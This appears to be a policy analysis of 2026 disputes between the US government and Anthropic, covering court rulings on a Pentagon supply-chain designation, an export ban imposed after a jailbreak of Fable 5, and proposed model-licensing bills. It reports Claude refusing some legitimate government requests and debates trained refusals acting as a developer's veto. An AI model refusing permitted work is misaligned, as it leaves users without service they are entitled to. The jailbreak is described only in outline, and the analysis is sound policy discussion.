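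Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The government may choose its suppliers, but the First Amendment bars it from punishing a company for criticism. She therefore asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties and, if so, whether the government would have imposed them anyway. Michael's memorandum was important evidence on the first question. He wrote that the risk had grown from a manageable negotiation into an unacceptable threat, and he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the causes.

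The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded. The two limits had been in force for two years, and nobody in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern. The private talks stayed polite. Hegseth first raised a designation after newspapers had reported the dispute, and the penalties came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

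She also found very little evidence of danger. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. The government then dropped this argument and said its real concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect.

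The procedure was poor too. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although the rules gave that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth sent six congressional committees identical letters that did not discuss milder measures. The department prepared its factual case one business day after he announced the result.

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks, so a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary". The government's lawyers admitted that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. But Lin rejected one of Anthropic's broader claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to replace Claude through ordinary purchasing.

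### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic accepted that it trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from helping government users. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that a supplier that shapes a product in this way can "manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function, a risk the 2018 law covers. The two judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

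The majority said Anthropic's lack of access to installed models did not change the result, because the military needs new versions and cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". It also found that Hegseth did not have to examine each contractor's use of Claude before choosing a complete break. The department should perhaps have given notice earlier, but the majority considered any error harmless because the department had since heard Anthropic's objections and rejected them in June. On free speech, the majority held that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

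The two courts interpreted the same incidents differently. In one incident, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive asked a defence contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports in the appeal file identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The majority found that the executive's question had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin stressed that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the department before the penalties that he did not object to it.

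Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage", so she read it to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion. She thought Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

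The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and she did not rule on the broader one. They do disagree about motive. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, since he offered to drop the penalty if Anthropic signed. But Michael complained about the press in his memorandum, an official finding of risk, which supports Lin's view. Both motives were probably present, because a contract dispute can explain the removal of Claude from military systems but not easily a ban on unrelated business.

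For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but it can't enforce the wider ban that Hegseth posted. The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), complained that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, so it isn't neutral, but Henderson made much the same point.

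Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse relies on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, and appeal courts turn down most such requests.

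### Who holds the veto

The government's best argument appeals to democracy. Voters choose the president, and Congress decides what the armed forces may do. Anthropic's limits affected only uses that Congress had left lawful, so by insisting on them the company substituted its own judgment for the law's. A company that makes aircraft does not choose their missions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank that supports the administration, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. It objected to a supplier that the military cannot do without and that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

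AI makes this problem harder than it is with aircraft. A manufacturer loses control of a plane once it is delivered, but the military must keep returning to an AI developer for better models, and each time the developer decides what the new version will refuse to do. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on written principles meant to give it values of its own. Nobody can inspect a model and list every order it would refuse, so an officer might discover a refusal in the middle of a battle. On this view, a developer has a practical veto even if it never touches an installed model and signs every contract it is offered.

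Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December shows how far apart the sides were. He said that Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to their limits if the department called to ask for them. Anthropic may have seen this as flexibility, but an officer facing an incoming missile would see a required call as a veto.

Amodei replied that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company based its limits on what it knew about its product. It had tested Claude and did not trust it to choose human targets, as an engineer might refuse to certify a bridge for a heavier load. The department tested each new version itself and decided whether to install it. If it disliked the limits, Anthropic would help it buy from someone else.

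That answer deals well with sabotage but less well with dependence. Tests can catch many refusals before a model goes into service, but they cannot cover every situation in a war. If only a few companies make the best models, buying elsewhere may also mean accepting a worse model.

The government's argument, however, applies to every developer, because any of them can retrain its model, including one that has signed an any-lawful-use term. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is equally true of the models that replaced Claude. The majority answered that Anthropic had openly said what it would refuse. But this makes candour a reason for distrust, and a developer that shared Anthropic's views might learn to keep quiet. If retraining is the real worry,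 suitable remedies are better testing, several suppliers, or a say in training, which would take the government to level 3.

### Whether the exclusion hurt Anthropic

The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size, since the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The threat to its other business was far larger. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least twenty times the agreement's yearly value.

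Some of the damage began immediately. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Military contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and in many cases looked for ways to end it.

The worst forecast did not come true. The government pointed to reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June, and the company sold shares to the public in November. But Lin's order had suspended the widest penalties after four weeks, so growth after 26 March shows little about what those penalties would have done. Demand for AI was also rising quickly, which could have hidden lost sales. The narrower exclusion stayed in force and did not stop the company from growing.

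A penalty can deter other companies even if its target survives. The contractors that reviewed their use of Claude could see what they might lose by refusing, and so could every other developer with a Pentagon contract to renew.

### The signs that mattered

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January gave observers seven weeks' notice of a dispute over permitted uses. It was weak evidence that anything worse would follow, because large customers often impose standard terms. Stronger signs came in late February and March.

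| Sign | What happened | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline | Three days to accept the term | Before it expired |
| A penalty beyond defence work | A ban on all commercial dealings with military contractors | 27 February |
| Presidential involvement | An order to every federal agency | 27 February |
| Talks behind the penalty | "Very close" to a deal on 4 March | Later, in court filings |

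A deadline means little without its context, because many negotiations have one. The department gave Anthropic three days but allowed itself six months to replace Claude. The short deadline put pressure on Anthropic without addressing the risk of sabotage or disruption. If the department had feared sabotage, it would have wanted Claude out sooner, and it could have let the talks continue if its concern was disruption.

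The ban on unrelated business was the most informative sign. A customer can protect itself by not buying, and it gains no further protection if a company that makes boots for the army stops using Claude to write its advertisements. Government lawyers soon retreated from the ban, telling Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an account by the law firm Wiley. An observer should therefore check what the lawyers will defend before assuming that a threat will last. But law firms had already advised contractors to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, so a ban with no legal basis affected decisions for about a month.

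Trump's involvement turned one department's dispute into government-wide policy. It also made backing down more embarrassing for officials who might have preferred a deal. An online post normally binds nobody, but it should be taken as seriously as an order when its author can punish disobedience. Agencies treated Trump's post as an order and cut off Claude before anyone had made a formal finding. Lin likewise treated Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings as binding, because he led the department, demanded immediate compliance, and could quietly deny contracts to companies that ignored him.

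The continued talks are the best evidence that the department still wanted Claude, on terms that would let the government decide its uses. The department sent Anthropic new contract wording the morning after calling it a threat. It had little reason to do that if it had decided to stop using Claude, but good reason if it wanted Anthropic's consent, because it could offer to lift the penalty in exchange. That conclusion holds whether the talks disproved retaliation, as government lawyers argued, or officials meant to punish Anthropic in public and then settle in private, as Lin concluded.

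## Judging bans on access to models

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the US military could do with Claude. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department claimed the wider power to decide who in the world could use the company's two newest models. Its export-control directive barred foreigners from using them without a licence. The directive put the government at level 2 on the scale of control and lasted 18 days.

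### From limited access to a recall

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in early April 2026. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the company did not release it to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave 12 American technology and finance firms access, and then about 40 more after consulting US security agencies. These firms could repair their software before hackers found the flaws.

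The government first objected in late April, when Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. This objection had no legal force, and officials soon softened it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration later approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad.

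Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more organizations. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when the government asked. News reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Washington Post reported that the affair damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls.

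On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved it (carried in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

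Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it on 11 June. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. But Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

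Officials and Amodei spoke in three calls the next day, which the two sides describe differently. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic denied there was any begging and said officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Amodei asked for more time and information and did not agree to withdraw the model. The company received the order at 5.21 p.m.

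### How one letter creates a licence requirement

Export controls normally work through published rules. The Commerce Department lists the goods, software and technology that need a licence, and usually invites public comment before changing the rules. It can avoid that delay by sending a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department authority over exports of sensitive civilian technology. It also allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
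2. The department's regulations let it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.
3. The department writes to the company in confidence.
4. Once the company has the letter, it faces civil and criminal penalties if it exports the item without a licence.

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on both the Act's interim controls and the military-intelligence regulation, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had fairly often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's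 letter was far broader because it covered every foreign person in every country.

It also covered foreigners inside the United States, through a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil has legally exported it to that person's home country. If a French engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, for example, her employer has exported the code to France. The rule exempts permanent residents, but it applied to many of Anthropic's staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

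The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone that evening, while its older models stayed available. An observer who read only the text of the order would not have learned that Americans lost access too.

### Whether using a model is an export

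Lutnick's legal theory was new. Fable 5's users send requests and receive answers over the internet, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that giving customers remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

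The government had two possible replies. One relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this, so an adversary might obtain much of what makes a model valuable without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work. With effort, people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

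The government could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, are controlled technology. Rozenshtein thought this arguable and called the legal framework "facially plausible". But the argument would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

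No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The government likewise withdrew from the FBI's case against Apple before a ruling. The Commerce Department can therefore send another such letter without having to get around an earlier ruling against it.

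### How access came back

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Anthropic described the organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

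| Date | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | US organizations on an approved list | No customers |
| 1 July | The same list, with talks on adding others | The public, worldwide |

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

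Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It promised to report serious jailbreaks, share its intelligence on hackers before publishing it, and set aside computing power for government testing and research. The company says it had already been doing some of this for nearly two years. Lutnick's letter of 26 June says more broadly that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Neither he nor the company has publicly explained what "releases" means.

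Foreign Glasswing partners waited longest. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when they could get access to Mythos 5. By September, Anthropic had released an upgraded Fable for general sale, but the matching version of Mythos was still limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By itself, that limit is weak evidence of government control, because Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos from the start.

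### A security measure or leverage

The government says it acted against a specific danger. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that the order had nothing to do with past feuds and would end when Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Critics suspected that officials were using the jailbreak to pressure a company they already disliked. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former official in the same administration, who could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

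The best evidence against the government's account is that other models could do what Fable 5 did. Anthropic tested less capable models on the flaws from Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could write it too. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, arguing that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

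These tests show that the demonstration was fairly harmless, but they are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards work. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. If a few prompts could get past the safeguards for a simple task, officials had reason to ask whether other prompts would work for a dangerous one. An administration official made a similar argument to Axios, saying that rival models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level.

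Anthropic replied that its safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests, so a narrow jailbreak can succeed without unlocking dangerous abilities. It said the serious threat would be a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a broad range of them, and that nobody had found one. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own specialists thought highly of the protections that Lutnick had treated as inadequate two weeks earlier.

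The government shared its evidence badly. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Officials may have had more evidence than they disclosed. Semafor reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House believed an organization linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Such access would fit Lutnick's legal ground, the risk of foreign military use, much better than a jailbreak that Amazon found. But Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks, which would have left the company unable to fix the problem.

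The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted partners. The dispute over the partner list is a better explanation, as is the report that the NSA wanted export controls before Fable 5 came out. For weeks, some officials had evidently wanted more say over access, and the jailbreak gave them an urgent reason to take it.

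There is less evidence that the Pentagon dispute caused the order. Hegseth welcomed it, writing that "every passing day" showed he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, but the decision was not his. The published terms for lifting the controls do not mention surveillance, autonomous weapons or Anthropic's lawsuits. The company kept its two limits on military use and kept fighting in court. If officials meant to force concessions on those points, they gave up their strongest leverage when they lifted the controls after 18 days without getting any.

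The speed of the reversal is weaker evidence of the department's motive than it seems. A department would lift its order quickly if it was worried about one jailbreak and the company fixed it, or if it wanted influence over releases and the company promised to cooperate. The fix and the promise came in the same fortnight. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry, so the government had its own reasons to hurry.

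Most of the evidence is consistent with officials being sincerely concerned about security while also wanting lasting influence over who gets the most capable models. A government can reach level 2 for good reasons. Amodei himself had argued that month for letting the state block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. He objected to the lack of a fair process.

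### Customers and allies abroad

Foreign users lost the models without warning. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

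The immediate harm was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few organizations could have become dependent on it. Customers could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8. The lasting damage was to trust, since a hospital or bank that builds its systems around an American model now knows it can lose access because of a letter it may never see, even if its own government is a close ally.

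*Sovereign by necessity?* argues that most countries cannot train leading models because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power involved. It recommends negotiated guarantees of access, local computing capacity and models whose weights anyone can download. Downloadable models are a real but weaker alternative. In July, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model of this kind, with the best closed models on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 fully breached the network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The United States cannot use export controls to recall a downloaded copy, just as it could not recall Zimmermann's encryption program. A ban that pushes allies towards Chinese models would therefore reduce Washington's control, which the ban was meant to increase.

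### Other developers since June

No similar letter to another developer has become public. That is only moderate evidence that none exists, because these letters are confidential. Customers would notice a ban on a widely used model, but a letter that delayed an unreleased model could stay secret for much longer.

OpenAI accepted limits on a model release without any known order to do so. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and called it a "short-term step". It was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. An administration official had also told Axios that any future model above the Mythos threshold would need to go through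 the government before release. The order named only Anthropic, but it may have changed how other companies behave.

In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, told The Information that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael does not run export controls and his remark is not binding, but it is in tension with Sacks's assurance in June that the order was not an attempt to control the industry.

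The Commerce Department took a more orthodox route when it wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. It published a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The licence requirement applies to the chips, so the rule doesn't settle whether using a model is an export.

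### A test for the next ban

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models had the same abilities, what would end the restriction and who would decide. Observers can ask much the same questions about any ban.

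| Question | Letter to Anthropic, June | Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | Rule on remote access to chips, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a stated technical finding? | Not in the letter | None published | It defines the chips and uses it covers |
| Does it bind comparable products? | No, one company's models | No, one company agreed | Yes |
| Is there a path to removal? | A licence, with no published criteria | OpenAI expected wider release within weeks | A licence, under a published rule |
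| Does the condition concern the hazard? | Mostly, but with promises about future releases | Not public | Yes, who uses the chips |

If a government bans access to a model without publishing the finding behind the ban, that is only a weak sign that it is seeking control, because it has good reason not to publish instructions for a cyberattack. Withholding the finding from the developer as well is a stronger sign, because the developer could keep it secret, and a government that wanted the fault fixed would want to share it.

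Selective treatment is harder to judge when one model is ahead of the others. A fair comparison is possible only once a rival releases a model that matches it. If the rival can sell that model without restriction despite similar weaknesses, the security explanation for the earlier ban becomes much less convincing.

A path to lifting a ban counts only if the company can follow it. During the talks in June, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, although many security experts say no developer knows how to build them. Officials could have kept a ban on those terms in place for as long as they liked. The new classifier gave the department something it could test, which is one of the better signs that the department wanted the problem solved.

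Observers can learn the most about a ban's purpose from what the government accepts in exchange for lifting it. Suppose the department blocks a developer's next model over a jailbreak. If it lifts the ban when testers can no longer reproduce the jailbreak, the ban was probably about safety. If the jailbreak still works when the ban ends, and the developer has just signed a contract term allowing the Pentagon any lawful use of its models, the ban was almost certainly leverage to get that term.

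## Judging licensing conditions and demands for ownership

The ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, but a licensing system or a government shareholding can outlast the dispute that produced it. Licensing lets a government approve or reject every new model a developer makes, and a shareholding gives it rights until it sells. Both also have respectable precedents. Drug companies need approval for new medicines, and many governments own shares in banks and energy firms. An observer therefore has to look at the terms to judge whether either is a warning sign.

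### Approval before release

In early December 2026 no American law required a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created the voluntary scheme for early government access. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department's testing agreements are also voluntary. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to have their models evaluated before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2024.

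Officials seem to have more say in practice. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal rules for AI, wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) also describe approval before release as the administration's current approach. The limited release of GPT-5.6 is the clearest public example. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because there is no public record of a delay that nobody announces.

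An informal veto should worry an observer more than a formal one, because officials can ask for anything when the only requirement is to keep them happy. Under a licensing law, a developer can find out what it has to prove and where it can appeal.

Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also asked Emil Michael to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Michael had written the Pentagon's risk memorandum on Anthropic.

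The Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Such audits are a common safety measure, and the deadline does not single out a company. But if, from January, a developer that missed the deadline finds its next release stalled without explanation, the audit has become an unwritten licensing condition.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three proposals that would write such powers into law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to organize evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

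| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary (July text) | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary |
| When a model is blocked | After a finding of imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Until the government approves its release | If it seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Who tests it | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
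| Backers | Democrats | Democrats | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Status on 5 December | Revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the emergency procedure in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would need a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for every order and the conditions for ending it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

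Lutnick's letter of 12 June would have failed this test because he gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger and no end date. The jailbreak might not have counted as a catastrophic risk either. The July text requires a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A model's help with a cyberweapon counts only if that help isn't publicly available elsewhere. Other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, though perhaps not everything that a better jailbreak might unlock.

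A federal official would have to use the procedure to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick cited a different risk, foreign military use. A future secretary could do the same and argue that the procedure did not apply.

The secretary would also have a great deal of influence over the regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill establishes the under secretary for AI security in a single line of its definitions and has the commerce secretary appoint this official. The under secretary would owe the job to the secretary, and so would be a poor check on the secretary's judgment.

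The FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model unless an official intervenes, while the MONITOR Act requires an official's approval first. A slow or hostile department could therefore block a release under the MONITOR Act by not deciding the application, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to make a finding. Anyone reading the MONITOR Act should check whether it sets a deadline after which an application succeeds automatically or goes to a judge.

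The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Placing officials inside companies sometimes precedes a takeover. In Iran, government officials sat in on company decisions a few years before nationalization. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants for decades without running the plants. The warning sign would be evaluators telling engineers what to build as well as reporting what they find.

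Another part of the SAFE AI Act involves more government control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. A government that limits computing power or research methods is at level 3 on the scale of control, even if it treats every company alike and has an excellent safety reason.

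The bill's timing is also a problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the safety standards are among the delayed measures, then for a year and a half the secretary could stop a model before anyone knew what standard it had to meet. The sponsors promise "due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, and describe the emergency power as targeted at "a serious and immediate danger". The bill will need to define both phrases as precisely as the FRONTIER Act defines its terms.

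None of the three is law. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the bills' chances in committee, but Trump can still veto them. Republican support has also fallen. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) named three Republicans and three Democrats behind the July bill, but no Republican has formally signed on to the revised one.

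The revision also dropped a plan to override state laws on the same risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate Senate draft in September that would have kept such an override. States may act sooner than Congress. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a report commissioned by California's governor recommended letting the state order emergency shutdowns and "cap" AI systems' ability to build their own successors. The governor-elect has promised to start work on the recommendations in January.

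### When a licence becomes a lever

ARI says any power to stop a model should follow "a fair and clearly defined procedure". A licence is a safety rule if it covers every comparable model, its standard is published, someone independent of the licensing official can overturn a refusal, and its conditions reduce the danger that justifies the licence. It becomes a way to pressure developers when an official decides case by case and can ask for something else in return for approval.

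The last of these conditions is the hardest to fake, and American courts have long applied a version of it to building permits. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of the Nollans, a California couple who wanted to replace their beach house. A state agency would allow this only if they let the public walk across their beachfront. The agency was mainly worried that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road. The court saw no connection between the view and the path, and held that without one the condition was "an out-and-out plan of extortion". In 1994 it added that a condition must be roughly proportionate to the harm. These rulings concern land, and a court might not extend them to AI, but an observer can still use the reasoning.

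A duty to report serious jailbreaks is connected to the danger of releasing a model, but a duty to drop a lawsuit, or to let the government use the model for any lawful purpose, is not. Nvidia and AMD accepted a similarly unconnected condition in August 2025, when they agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. The payment did not reduce any threat the chips posed to American security, and if they posed none, the government had no security reason to withhold the licences.

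There are so few developers that a government can aim a general rule at one of them, so its record of decisions is more informative than the wording of its rules. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer that would not let its model choose targets, applies for a licence. The ministry approves a rival's similar model in three weeks but keeps Larkfield waiting for four months. An official then mentions that the application might move faster if Larkfield reconsidered its limits on use. Even if every published rule is fair, the ministry is using the delay to reach level 1.

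A licensing office also needs enough staff to do its job. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that many parts of a safety system already exist, including voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's proposed testing requirement would be effective only if the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Otherwise, officials can approve models without adequate testing or let a queue form, which is also dangerous because someone has to decide which models go first.

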